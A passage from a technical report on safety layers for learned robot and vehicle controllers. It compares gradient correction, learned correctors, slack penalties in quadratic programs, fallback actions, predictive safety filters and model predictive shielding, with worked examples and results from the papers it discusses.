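The number Zₖ is the largest absolute component of the slope, so the action component with the largest absolute slope moves by exactly η at each step. The layer stops when the action passes or after K steps. With η = 0.05 and K = 20, no action component can change by more than 1 in total.

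In the pillar example, the robot must move forward or backward at a speed of at least 0.5, and the policy proposes a₂ = 0.01. Suppose the learned cost minus the threshold δ equals the amount by which the action violates the constraint. Ten correction steps bring a₂ to 0.51, which is safe and almost the nearest safe action.

When the wall that limits the forward speed to 0.4 is added, the cost is the larger of the two violations. The action again moves forward, because the pillar violation is larger at first. After eight steps it reaches 0.41 and from then on alternates between 0.46, where the wall violation is larger, and 0.41, where the pillar violation is. The layer runs out of steps and returns 0.41, which is unsafe, even though the safe action a₂ = −0.5 was available. It stays on the forward side because the lowest cost there is a local minimum, from which every small change raises the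 cost.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps don't always converge even to a local optimum. Their remedy is to start close to a good answer. In a first stage, they train the policy itself with a fixed penalty on estimated costs above δ, and the gradient steps then correct what remains. They tested the stages separately on a four-legged robot with a speed limit and a quadrotor that has to follow a path within a boundary:

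| Version | Unsafe steps, speed limit | Unsafe steps, path tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 95.3% | 24.2% |
| Gradient steps only | 38.9% | 0.62% |
| Penalty in training only | 5.05% | 0.49% |
| Both stages | 0.63% | 0.09% |

On the speed-limit task, the unconstrained policy runs much faster than the limit, and gradient steps alone can't slow it enough to comply. The path-tracking figures are less reliable, because the paper's main comparison gives 48.4% without either stage and 0.17% with both. The ranking of the versions is still plausible.

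Across the six tasks, 0% to 1.5% of steps were unsafe with USL, compared with 2.6% to 18.8% with the 2018 safety layer. The comparison puts the older layer at a disadvantage because it was designed for signals that change gradually, such as the distance to a wall, and here it had to learn from a cost that is either 0 or 1. USL gave up reward for safety on one task, a Safety Gym navigation problem, where its reward was 6.4 and the older layer's was 13.6.

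Choosing an action with a limit of 20 steps took 2.5 milliseconds on a desktop computer, five times as long as with the unconstrained policy. Five steps were usually enough.

### A network trained to make the correction

The layer can avoid the search if a second network learns to predict its result. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network for systems with many action components, including a humanoid robot with 29 joints.

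The method uses a harm function h(s), which is positive when state s is unsafe and grows with the severity of the violation. For the humanoid, h measures how far any part of the robot reaches into a protected region, such as the space around a person. A network called the safety critic learns to predict Q_h(s, a), the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. An action passes if Q_h(s, a) + m ≤ 0, where m is a safety margin.

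The correcting network receives the state and the proposal p and outputs a change to the proposal. Training minimizes the average of

‖a − p‖² + λ · max(0, Q_h(s, a) + m),

where a is the corrected action. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second charges a price λ for failing the test. The price rises during training, so the network begins by leaving actions nearly unchanged and gradually gives safety priority. At run time, the correction takes one pass through the network, with no sampling or optimization.

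The same formula also determines what happens when no action passes. The second term is then positive everywhere, and with a large λ the minimum lies close to the action with the least predicted harm. To see how close, compare the minimizer a* with the least harmful action a₀. Since a* has the lowest total,

λ · (Q_h(s, a*) − Q_h(s, a₀)) ≤ ‖a₀ − p‖² ≤ D²,

where D is the largest distance between two allowed actions. The extra harm is therefore at most D²/λ. If each component ranges from −1 to 1, D² is 8 for two components and 116 for 29, so the same bound needs a price 14.5 times as high for the humanoid.

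The clearest test of FAITH is a one-dimensional system that accelerates and brakes, because the optimal controller is known. FAITH had no violations from starting states where safety was possible. From states where safety was impossible, the average peak harm was 0.1499, the same as under the optimal controller. In a Safety Gym task with a simulated car, FAITH again had no violations, while every method it was compared with had some.

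The humanoid results cover 4,096 simulated runs per task:

| Method | Safe runs, walking | Reward, walking | Safe runs, after a push | Reward, after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

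The barrier filter corrects only the robot's walking velocity, using a simple model of its motion. In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the filter's cautious setting and earned as much reward as its looser one, though the looser setting was unsafe in only 12 runs, compared with 2 for FAITH. After a push, FAITH had the most safe runs, but its 38-run lead over the cautious setting could be due to chance. It earned less reward because the robot sometimes gives up its balance and falls away from the protected region. The barrier filter cannot make the robot do this because it adjusts only walking velocity.

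Zhang, Singh and colleagues also compared the correcting network with sampling. They kept the policy and the critic but replaced the network with a search that draws 1,025 actions and takes the nearest one that passes. The search was 18 times slower. It did about as well as the network on the one-dimensional system, but on the car task the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 96.9%.

This is surprising for such a small action space, where 1,025 draws should find good candidates. One possible reason is that the nearest passing action tends to barely pass, so it is unsafe if the critic is slightly wrong. Another is that the policy had learned to work with the network and not with the search. The paper doesn't test either explanation, and it didn't run the search on the humanoid, where sampling should be hardest.

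The guarantee is limited because both learned parts can be wrong. The correcting network may return an action that fails the test, which the layer can detect by running the critic on the output. The critic may also rate an unsafe action as safe, and running it again won't reveal the error. The critic's training rule adds a bias, because it gives later harm less weight than the definition of Q_h does. The paper proves that training a policy behind a perfect filter loses no reward compared with the best safe policy, but it acknowledges that the learned filter is imperfect and has no formal guarantee.

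The results also depend on the training setup. With a quarter of the maximum penalty λ, the share of safe runs on the one-dimensional system dropped from 100% to 0.01%, while half the maximum kept it at 99.99%. Leaving out training data from a deliberately cautious policy reduced the share to 84% on average, with large differences between training runs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also ran the controller on a real humanoid, but only as demonstrations without safety statistics.

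### Choosing a method

| Method | Number of action components | Time per correction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Few, unless a large share of actions is safe | One test per draw, in parallel if possible | A returned action is as safe as the test is accurate; a failure proves nothing |
| Boundary search with a grid | Few for the grid, somewhat more for the directions | 14 tests for one direction in the example; the grid can take far longer | Finds a safe action if the safe set is wide enough for the grid and the test is accurate |
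| Gradient steps (USL) | Many, if the learned slope is accurate | 2.5 ms with up to 20 steps | None; can stop at a local minimum |
| Learned corrector (FAITH) | Tested with 29 | One pass through a network | None; depends on the critic and the correcting network |

When an action has two or three components and the safety test is fast and reliable, few methods work better than random sampling. Adding a boundary search along the line from the proposed action to the best sample shortens the correction and takes about a dozen more tests. If the equations are known and the layer must be able to prove that no safe action exists, a mixed-integer program is the better choice.

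When there are dozens of components, only the learned methods here are fast enough, and they work best as a source of candidates. The layer can run the learned corrector first, check its output with a verified test, such as a reachable-set check, and use the remaining time for a search only if the output fails. The test has to be independent of the critic, because an action that the critic wrongly rates as safe would also pass a test based on the critic.

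## Relaxing constraints when no action meets them all

When the constraints conflict, the controller must still send the motors a command. A safety layer can compute one by letting its QP violate constraints and adding a penalty for violations to the objective. The form and size of the penalty determine which constraints the layer violates and by how much. If the penalty is too small, the layer also violates constraints when a safe action exists.

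### The softened problem

A slack variable εᵢ is a nonnegative amount by which the corrected action may exceed limit i. The softened QP adds a penalty for slack to the cost:

minimize ‖a − p‖² + penalty subject to gᵢ · a ≤ bᵢ + εᵢ and εᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

This problem always has a solution, because with enough slack any action within the actuator limits is acceptable. As in the feasibility test, the slack does not apply to the actuator limits themselves. The distance term has no factor of ½ here, so the multipliers are twice those in the earlier sections.

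A linear penalty charges ρ(ε₁ + ε₂ + …), and a quadratic one charges κ(ε₁² + ε₂² + …). A layer can also use a single slack variable that loosens all the constraints by the same amount. In the running example with C1, C2 and C3, these choices lead to different actions even when the price is very high:

| Penalty | Corrected action | C1 broken by | C2 broken by | C3 broken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
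| Linear | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Quadratic | (0.242, 0.144) | 0.042 | 0.07 | 0.056 |
| One shared slack | (0.258, 0.142) | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Linear, no slack for C2 | (0.2, 0.025) | 0 | 0 | 0.175 |

The certificate of conflict explains the numbers. Its weights were 0.6, 1 and 0.8 and its gap was 0.14, so the violations of any action satisfy

0.6ε₁ + ε₂ + 0.8ε₃ ≥ 0.14.

Putting the whole violation on C2, the constraint with the largest weight, reaches 0.14 with the smallest linear penalty. A quadratic penalty spreads the violation across the constraints in proportion to their weights. The linear penalty gives the smallest total violation (0.14, compared with 0.168 for the quadratic penalty), and the shared slack gives the smallest maximum violation.

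This calculation doesn't account for how dangerous each violation is. C2 requires the robot to back away from the slanted wall at a speed of 0.1. Under the linear penalty, the robot moves toward that wall at 0.04, while under the quadratic penalty it backs away at only 0.03. If C2 has no slack, the robot backs away at 0.1, but its forward speed drops to 0.025 and the cart behind it catches up.

The difference grows if the conflict lasts. Suppose the robot has moved closer to the slanted wall, so that C2 requires it to back away at 0.2, while the other two limits are unchanged. The linear penalty still gives (0.2, 0.2), because each unit of violation adds the same penalty as the one before. The quadratic penalty gives (0.272, 0.104), so the robot backs away at 0.08. Unlike a quadratic penalty, a linear one may therefore leave the action unchanged as a violation worsens.

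A layer can combine the linear and quadratic penalties. With ρ = 10 and κ = 1,000, the three original violations are about 0.041, 0.071 and 0.055, almost the same as under the quadratic penalty alone. However, the linear term keeps the slack at zero when a safe action exists.

### When the penalty is exact

An exact penalty gives the same action as the original QP whenever all the constraints can be met together. Much of the work on such penalties comes from model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead by solving an optimization problem at every time step. For a linear penalty to be exact, its weight ρ must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier of the original problem, as Wu and Braatz (2024) state in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, citing *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive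 Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000).

Slack on constraint i initially lowers the distance term at a rate equal to the constraint's multiplier λᵢ and raises the penalty at a rate of ρ. If ρ is larger than λᵢ, violating the constraint increases the sum of the two terms.

With only C1 and C2, the multipliers are 2.31 and 1.19, so the penalty weight on the slack must exceed 2.31. At a weight of 1, the layer returns (0.62, 0.34), which violates C1 by 0.42, even though (0.2, 0.025) is safe. Raising the weight from 1 reduces this violation linearly until it reaches zero at 2.31, and any higher weight gives the same safe action. A single shared slack loosens both constraints together, so its weight must exceed the sum of the multipliers, 3.5.

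Wu and Braatz rewrite the softened QP as a search over the multipliers alone, with each multiplier between zero and the penalty weight on its constraint. The weight therefore caps how strongly a constraint can correct the action. With a weight of 1, the multiplier of C1 stops at 1 instead of rising to 2.31, and the correction is too weak to bring the action back to the limit.

Their solver handles the rewritten problem in a number of iterations that depends only on the number of constraints and the chosen accuracy. For an accuracy of one in a million, their formula gives about 80 iterations for the seven constraints in the running example (C1 to C3 and four motor limits) and about 240 for the 56 constraints of Pham and colleagues' robot arm. A designer can therefore work out the longest possible computation time before the system runs. General QP solvers are often faster on average, but they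 don't usually offer such a bound.

### Choosing the price

The exactness condition is hard to apply directly because the multipliers depend on the state and the proposed action. According to Wu and Braatz, Kerrigan and Maciejowski calculate a lower bound on the penalty weight by solving a sequence of linear programs over a chosen set of states. Wu and Braatz call this complicated and suggest tuning the penalty weight like any other weight in the objective.

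A bound similar to the one on extra harm for the learned corrector FAITH limits the violation when the penalty weight ρ is below the threshold. If a safe action exists, the total violation is at most D²/ρ, where D is again the largest distance between two allowed actions. D² is 8 in the running example, so a weight of 1,000 limits the total violation to 0.008 even if the penalty isn't exact. A small safety margin on each limit can absorb a violation of that size, provided the margins don't make the constraints conflict.

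Very large penalty weights also have drawbacks. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a linear penalty term that is too small can lose exactness, while a large one may be harmful. In a safety layer, a large weight can do harm when a constraint has a very flat slope. Suppose the slope has length 0.01 and the proposed action exceeds the limit by 0.01. Removing the violation takes a correction of length 1, half the full range of a motor. With a penalty weight of 1,000, the layer makes that correction. With a weight of 50, it moves the action by only 0.25 and leaves a violation of 0.0075. The smaller correction may be better if the limit already includes a generous margin.

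A layer can avoid most of this tuning by first running the feasibility test's linear program. It then solves the original QP, without slack, if the constraints are compatible, and the softened QP if they conflict. This way, the slack penalty affects only the states in which some violation is unavoidable. Without the test, positive slack could mean either a real conflict or a penalty that is too low.

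If the linear penalty is high enough, switching between the two problems doesn't have to make the action jump. Suppose the forward speed required by C3 rises slowly from zero. Up to 0.025, the three constraints are compatible and the corrected action is (0.2, 0.025). Beyond that, a high linear penalty gives an action with the required forward speed and a rightward speed of 0.2, so the action changes continuously as the conflict begins. Switching to a separate fallback action, which the next section covers, could change the command abruptly at that point.

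### Quadratic penalties always leave a violation

A purely quadratic penalty, such as the training penalty in *SAGE*, leaves some violation when a constraint binds and the penalty weight κ is finite, because the first bit of slack adds almost nothing to the penalty. For a single constraint whose gradient has length 1, the fraction of the original violation that remains is 1/(1 + κ).

*MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a quadratic penalty on one shared slack variable. Its policy is a QP with coefficients learned by reinforcement learning, and a fixed number of solver iterations computes the action. These iterations return a number even when the learned constraints conflict, so the method includes the slack to ensure that the QP has a solution. A worked example in the paper uses a penalty weight of 10. In this report's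 running example, a shared slack with that weight would violate both C1 and C2 by 0.117, although a safe action exists.

This matters less for the paper's controller than it would for a safety layer. The controller's constraints have learned coefficients and don't have to correspond to physical limits, so slack in the QP isn't necessarily a safety violation. The paper gives a separate test that can prove that the resulting actions keep the system's state within its real bounds. If the constraints represent physical limits, any slack that remains means that a physical limit is violated.

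That is the case in Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, who protect a simulated four-legged robot from falling. Five neural networks predict whether the robot will stay up over the next few steps, and the layer uses a pessimistic average of their predictions. It turns the prediction into one linear constraint, g · a ≥ c, and solves

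minimize ‖a − p‖² + κξ² subject to g · a + σξ ≥ c and ξ ≥ 0.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the five predictions, so the layer allows more slack when the networks disagree. If the proposal falls short of the constraint by v = c − g · p, the solution is

a = p + v · g / (‖g‖² + σ²/κ).

Without the term σ²/κ this would be the exact projection. Substituting the solution into the constraint shows that the share of the shortfall that remains is

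σ² / (κ‖g‖² + σ²).

The share is zero only if all five networks agree exactly. With the paper's price of 1,000 and an assumed σ of 0.2, it depends heavily on the slope of the prediction:

| Length of g | Share of the shortfall left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 29% |
| 0.001 | 98% |

The leftover violation is negligible when the slope is steep, but the layer barely enforces the constraint when the slope is flat. Flat slopes are plausible because the critic's training penalizes steep ones. Ju and colleagues describe the correction as the smallest change that satisfies the constraint, with slack for cases where the constraint can't be met. But their formula includes no action limits, and without them some action always satisfies a single linear constraint with a nonzero slope. The slack therefore never resolves a conflict, and it weakens every correction the layer makes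 while the networks' outputs disagree.

Weaker corrections may still be justified when the networks disagree, because their slope may point in the wrong direction and a large correction along it could make the robot fall. But wide disagreement could equally be a reason for more caution, which the pessimistic average only partly provides.

A linear penalty would keep the formula just as simple. With a price of ρ per unit of shortfall, the solution is

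a = p + min(v / ‖g‖², ρ/2) · g.

This gives the exact projection when the required push is below the cap, and applies a limited correction otherwise. A designer who wants weaker corrections under uncertainty can lower ρ as σ rises.

In simulation, the robot completed more runs with this layer than with an unprotected policy or a policy with a learned barrier function, under noisy actions and under external pushes. The comparisons test the whole system, including the critic and the changes to training, so they don't show whether the slack itself helped.

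### Giving some constraints priority

Designers usually know that some violations are worse than others, and the simplest way to use that knowledge is to give the most important constraints no slack. In their satellite layer, McQuinn and colleagues give slack variables only to constraints that are low-priority or that the satellite may break. Each slack variable has its own quadratic penalty, and the paper gives 10¹² as an example of a suitably large weight.

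If the QP's cost adds the squared distance and a positive multiple of each squared slack, it has exactly one solution, even when every constraint has slack. They also state that at least one constraint must have no slack for the solution to be unique, but this isn't necessary. The better reason to omit slack from some constraints is that their limits must hold.

A penalty weight of 10¹² makes the violation left by a quadratic penalty negligible, but it can cause numerical trouble when the constraints conflict. In the running example, the penalty would be about 10¹⁰, while the squared distance to the proposal is below 1. A solver that stops at a relative accuracy of one in 10⁸ could have an error of about 100 in the objective, far more than the distance term. With two action components and these three constraints, the least-violating action is unique, so the distance term hardly matters. With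 more components, many actions may tie for the smallest violation, and the solver could return one far from the proposal.

Different penalty coefficients can also express priorities, though less reliably. Under a high linear penalty, the violation goes to the constraint with the lowest ratio of penalty coefficient to certificate weight. With equal coefficients this is C2, with a ratio of 1, followed by C3 with 1.25 and C1 with 1.67. Raising C2's coefficient by slightly more than 25% moves the entire violation to C3. Under a quadratic penalty, even a hundredfold increase in C2's coefficient leaves all three constraints violated, by 0.083 for C1, 0.0014 for C2 and 0.111 for C3.

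Fixed penalty weights can fail to protect an important constraint when many minor ones oppose it. Suppose the important constraint requires a ≤ 0 and has weight 5, while ten minor ones require a ≥ 1 and have weight 1 each. Setting a = 0 breaks all ten minor constraints by 1, for a penalty of 10. Setting a = 1 breaks only the important one, for a penalty of 5, so the layer chooses a = 1. With only four minor constraints, the same weights would protect the important one, because the penalty for a = 0 would be 4.

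Wu and Braatz run into a similar problem because their method needs a penalty for violating each constraint, including actuator limits. They point out that using the same penalty for every constraint could produce an action that respects the state limits but that no actuator can deliver. They therefore set higher penalties for the actuator limits. This makes such actions less likely, but a large enough conflict among the penalties can still produce one. Allowing no slack in the actuator limits rules them out, but it means giving up their solver.

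A ranked relaxation replaces prices with an order. It first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important constraints, subject to the actuator limits. It then fixes that violation and finds the smallest possible violation of the next group, and so on. Among the actions that remain, it returns the one nearest to the proposal. The order alone decides the outcome in the running example:

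| Order of importance | Corrected action | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| C2, C1, C3 | (0.2, 0.025) | C3 by 0.175 |
| C3, C2, C1 | (0.433, 0.2) | C1 by 0.233 |
| C1, C3, C2 | (0.2, 0.2) | C2 by 0.14 |

Each rank requires solving one more linear program, which takes little computation for a small layer. The number of minor constraints and differences in units between ranks no longer matter. However, under a strict order, even a slight improvement in a higher rank justifies any amount of damage in a lower one. For example, backing away from a wall slightly faster could justify letting the cart hit the robot at full speed. Ranks therefore suit limits that differ in kind, such as structural damage and wear on the satellite's wheels. For limits of similar importance, a combined linear and quadratic penalty within one rank is more sensible.

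### A test with three agents

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues compare layers with and without slack most directly. In their experiments, three agents try to reach their targets without colliding, each controlling its own acceleration. Each agent has two collision constraints, six in total, and the safety layer corrects all three agents' actions together. The layer with slack uses a linear penalty with a weight of 1,000, which they chose by inspection because calculating the multipliers takes too long.

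They trained a policy with each layer and one without any layer for 8,000 episodes, using ten random seeds, and then tested each policy for 100 episodes per seed. In normal conditions, there were no collisions with either layer during training or testing, so the benefit of slack only appeared in two harder settings. In one, the agents could start in unsafe positions, and in the other, a random disturbance moved the system after every step.

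| Setting and layer | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts, no layer | 174,267 | 1,387 | −94.5 |
| Unsafe starts, layer without slack | 27,210 | 137 | −84.1 |
| Unsafe starts, layer with slack | 3,977 | 53 | −136.4 |
| Disturbances, no layer | 194,844 | 1,500 | −92.0 |
| Disturbances, layer without slack | 112,190 | 678 | −89.7 |
| Disturbances, layer with slack | 3,899 | 41 | −86.5 |

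Averaged over the runs, the layer with slack cut training collisions by about 98% in both settings, while the layer without slack cut them by 84% under unsafe starts but only 42% under disturbances. The paper's table lists 59.57% of collisions as remaining in that last case, but its own counts give 57.6%, which matches the 42.42% reduction in the text.

Conflicts were common in both settings. The paper links an infeasible QP to 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of episodes with disturbances. The collision results fit this pattern, since the layer without slack did worst in the setting where its QP was infeasible most often.

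The cause of these failures is less clear. The QP in the paper has no limits on acceleration, so the three agents could in principle always satisfy the constraints by accelerating hard enough away from their common center. The infeasible cases may come from action limits that the printed QP omits, from errors in the learned slopes or from numerical problems in the solver. Slack helps with all three, but only action limits would make a real conflict between the constraints likely.

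In the two harder settings, the layer with slack still had about one collision for every two episodes in both training and testing, which is more than the paper's description of "very rare" suggests. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because agents that start too close together can't always separate in time. Too low a penalty on slack is a less likely explanation, because if a safe joint action exists within the policy's range of −1 to 1 for all six components, D² is 24 and the total violation in the linear model is at most 0.024.

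The training procedure creates another source of collisions by adding random exploration noise after projecting the proposed actions, so the agents don't carry out exactly the actions that the layer approved. The noise evidently wasn't enough to cause collisions in normal conditions, but a disturbance may have brought the agents close enough to the limits for the noise to cause them. Adding the noise before the projection would avoid this problem.

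Slack also had a drawback under unsafe starts, where the average reward was −136.4, compared with −84.1 for the layer without slack. The 95% confidence intervals of these averages don't overlap. The reward penalizes collisions, and the layer with slack had far fewer of them, so its agents must have stayed much further from their targets. According to the paper, the safety layers didn't reduce the agents' ability to reach their targets, and the results for unsafe starts were similar. The table supports this for disturbances but not for unsafe starts. The reward may have been lower because the layer spends many steps pushing agents apart after an unsafe start, during which they can't approach their targets.

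The comparison also favors slack because the layer without it couldn't correct the proposal when its QP had no solution, and the paper describes no fallback for such cases. The experiment therefore shows that breaking the constraints as little as possible is much safer than making no correction. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also argue that slack removes the need for a backup policy, but they didn't test their layer against one. Their softened QP minimizes the violation over a single step, so the action it chooses may leave the agents in a worse position for the next step than braking would.

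## Fallback actions and keeping a safe action available

A layer may have no corrected action to send even if its QP includes slack, because a solver can run out of time or stop with a numerical error. The motors still need a command. A fallback action is one that the designer has prepared for this situation. There are six main options:

| Fallback | What it assumes | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
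| Pass the proposal through | The policy is usually safe without the layer | Near the limits, where solvers fail most often |
| Clip the proposal to the actuator limits | No other limit matters at the moment | Near any obstacle |
| Repeat the last corrected action | The situation has hardly changed | In a turn, or when closing in on something |
| Brake | There is room to stop, and standing still is safe | At high speed, on ice or with traffic close behind |
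| Switch to a backup controller | The controller can recover from the current state | If the switch comes too late |
| Continue the last verified plan | The plan still fits the state and the surroundings | If the model was wrong or an obstacle has moved |

Clipping doesn't help in the running example because the unsafe proposed action is already within the motor limits. Standing still violates C2 by 0.1 and, with the cart close behind, C3 by 0.2.

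Braking is a natural fallback for vehicles, but it isn't guaranteed to work. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that brakes when no trajectory passes its safety check, and notes that this braking lacks the assurance of a verified trajectory. *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios* (2025) tests a backup controller for a car whose leader brakes suddenly. The controller prevented collisions at speeds up to 70 km/h, compared with 50 km/h for a conventional controller, but it did not prevent a crash at 90 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 90 km/h takes 65% more distance than stopping from 70 km/h.

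A backup controller works only from some states, and the layer has to switch while the system is still in one of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the layer must switch early enough to allow for sensing and switching delays. At 10 m/s, a system travels one meter during every tenth of a second of delay. According to the survey, the layer also needs a rule for handing control back without constant switching.

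### How one-step checks reach dead ends

Suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. Its safety layer runs every 0.1 seconds and accepts any action that avoids a collision during the next 0.1 seconds.

At 2 meters from the obstacle, the layer still allows the vehicle to drive on, because the next step covers only 1 meter, although a collision has been unavoidable for the last 8 meters. Under full braking, the vehicle covers 10 × 0.1 − ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.975 meters in one step, so the layer finds no solution only when less than that distance remains. If the vehicle then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s.

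Looking further ahead makes the crash milder:

| Look-ahead time | Distance below which the layer finds no solution | Impact speed under full braking from there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.975 m | 9.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 4.375 m | 7.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 10 m | 0 |

The dead end disappears only when the look-ahead covers the whole stop, which takes two seconds from 10 m/s and four from 20 m/s. A barrier function can avoid the problem by including the stopping distance, such as h = (distance to the obstacle) − v²/(2 × 5), where v is the speed. But such a function is hard to construct for systems with complicated motion and limited actuators.

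The same thing happens to controllers that plan several steps ahead. In a driving simulation in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024), a vehicle came so close to the edge of the road that no available control policy could keep it from leaving when its plans could end in any permitted state. The vehicle stayed within its limits when a suitable condition restricted where each plan could end.

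### Approving only actions with a safe continuation

A safety layer can keep a safe action available by approving an action only if a safe continuation exists after it. A safe continuation is a sequence of further actions that satisfies every constraint and ends in a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely. The layer stores this sequence and follows it if it finds no new one at the next step.

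For the vehicle, the continuation is full braking to a standstill. Driving on for one step takes 1 meter and stopping takes 10, so the layer allows driving on only if at least 11 meters remain. At 10.5 meters, it blocks driving on and applies the continuation it stored one step earlier, which stops the vehicle with half a meter to spare.

The terminal set contains the states in which a plan may end. Suppose the layer has a safe plan of N actions that ends in this set, and it applies the first action. If the model is correct, the system is now where the plan predicted, so the remaining N − 1 actions are still safe and still lead to the terminal set. Adding one more action that keeps the system there gives a new safe plan of N actions. As long as the model remains correct, the layer can construct a new plan this way at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

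The argument has five conditions:

- The system starts in a state from which a plan exists.
- The model is correct. If the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 meters and hits an obstacle 10 meters away at 4.5 m/s.
- Disturbances have a known bound, and every plan leaves room for the worst of them.
- From every state in the terminal set, some action keeps the system in the set.
- New information never makes the constraints stricter than the plan assumed.

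Krasowski and colleagues apply the same induction to single actions. They call an action provably safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one provably safe action.

The terminal set is usually the hard part. According to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025), sets that a system can always stay in are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems. States of rest are an easy substitute, but *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that they can drastically shrink the region in which the controller works. For example, a vehicle that plans one second ahead and must end each plan at rest can drive no faster than 5 m/s, even on an empty road.

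### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, combine the correction and the search for a continuation in one optimization problem. At every time step, their predictive safety filter solves

minimize ‖p − u₀‖ over all plans u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1)

subject to the limits on every predicted state and action, with the last state in the terminal set.

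The filter then applies u₀. It leaves the proposal p unchanged if some safe plan starts with p. For the vehicle at 10.5 meters, the filter brakes at only about 2.5 m/s² during the next step, because the vehicle can still come to a full stop afterwards.

Their terminal set has to meet a weaker condition than in the induction above. A terminal controller must keep the system within its limits once it has entered the set, but the system may leave the set again. The extended plan may then end outside the set, so the problem can become infeasible even with a perfect model. In that case the filter solves the problem with N − 1 steps, for which the rest of the old plan is a solution, then with N − 2, and so on. If it hasn't found a full-length plan by the time the horizon reaches zero, the system is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over.

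With a learned model, the real state drifts away from the prediction and the old plan no longer fits exactly. The filter allows for this by tightening the limits more and more along the plan. At step i it removes the fraction

εᵢ = ε (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2))

of each limit, where ε sets the size of the tightening, and ρ, a number below 1, describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. The filter also keeps its plans within the region where the model is accurate enough. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is a level of model error below which the system stays safe with the chosen probability. The theorem doesn't give this level, and they chose the values for their experiment by simulation.

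In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to learn to swing up from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) while its angle stayed between −60° and 185°. The terminal set contained the states within 30° of hanging with a speed of at most 30° per second, and the terminal controller switched the motor off. Every 20-step plan therefore had to bring the pendulum back down. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits at the end of a plan were 38% tighter than the real ones.

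The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, about 30 seconds in total, without breaking a limit along the way. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the learning policy broke the limits. The test supports the method for a system with two state variables, but it doesn't show whether the optimization stays fast enough for larger systems.

If the problem is infeasible, the filter solves a shorter one. This doesn't help when the solver has run out of time, so the layer then has to follow the stored plan directly, with a feedback controller to correct the drift. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes three options for a timeout: the latest safe trajectory from the unfinished computation, a part of the previous solution that is still valid, or a stopping trajectory. A separate controller can compute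 the stopping trajectory in parallel so it is ready when needed.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes UPSi, a predictive filter used during reinforcement learning. UPSi predicts the next state with a group of neural networks. It keeps its plans out of regions where the networks disagree too much, because the model lacks data there. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone, UPSi had fewer violations than an earlier filter with the same type of model, and the policies earned about as much reward as without a filter.

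The formal guarantee from Frauenknecht and colleagues does not cover these runs, because the implementation simplifies the uncertainty calculation and leaves out the feedback that limits drift. The filter's optimization problem therefore sometimes became infeasible, and they handled those steps with Wabersich and Zeilinger's backup scheme and with slack. They also name slow solver convergence as a main limitation.

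### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces the optimization with a simulation. The designer supplies a backup controller and a set of states from which that controller keeps the system safe forever. At each step, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by up to N steps of the backup controller. If the simulated system reaches the set without entering an unsafe state, the state after the proposed action is recoverable and the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

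The proof is another induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. At each step, the shield either passes an action that leads to another recoverable state or uses the backup controller, which also leads to one. If the simulation runs out of time, the shield can safely treat the next state as unrecoverable, because the backup controller still works from the current state.

The shield needs no solver, but it makes larger corrections than the predictive filter. At 10.5 meters from the obstacle, it brakes at the full 5 m/s² for the next step, because full braking is the backup controller's only maneuver. The shield can return control to the policy as soon as a proposed action passes the test again, so the vehicle doesn't have to stop completely.

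Bastani builds the backup controller from a recovery policy, which brings the system toward rest, and a second controller, which holds it there. The recovery policy can be a neural network with no guarantee of its own, because the shield checks where the policy leads before relying on it.

He tested the method on a simulated cart that must move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the unshielded policy was always safe, and the shield only reduced its reward. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded policy always was. A shield without the recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart could barely move because it had to stay in the region around a resting state.

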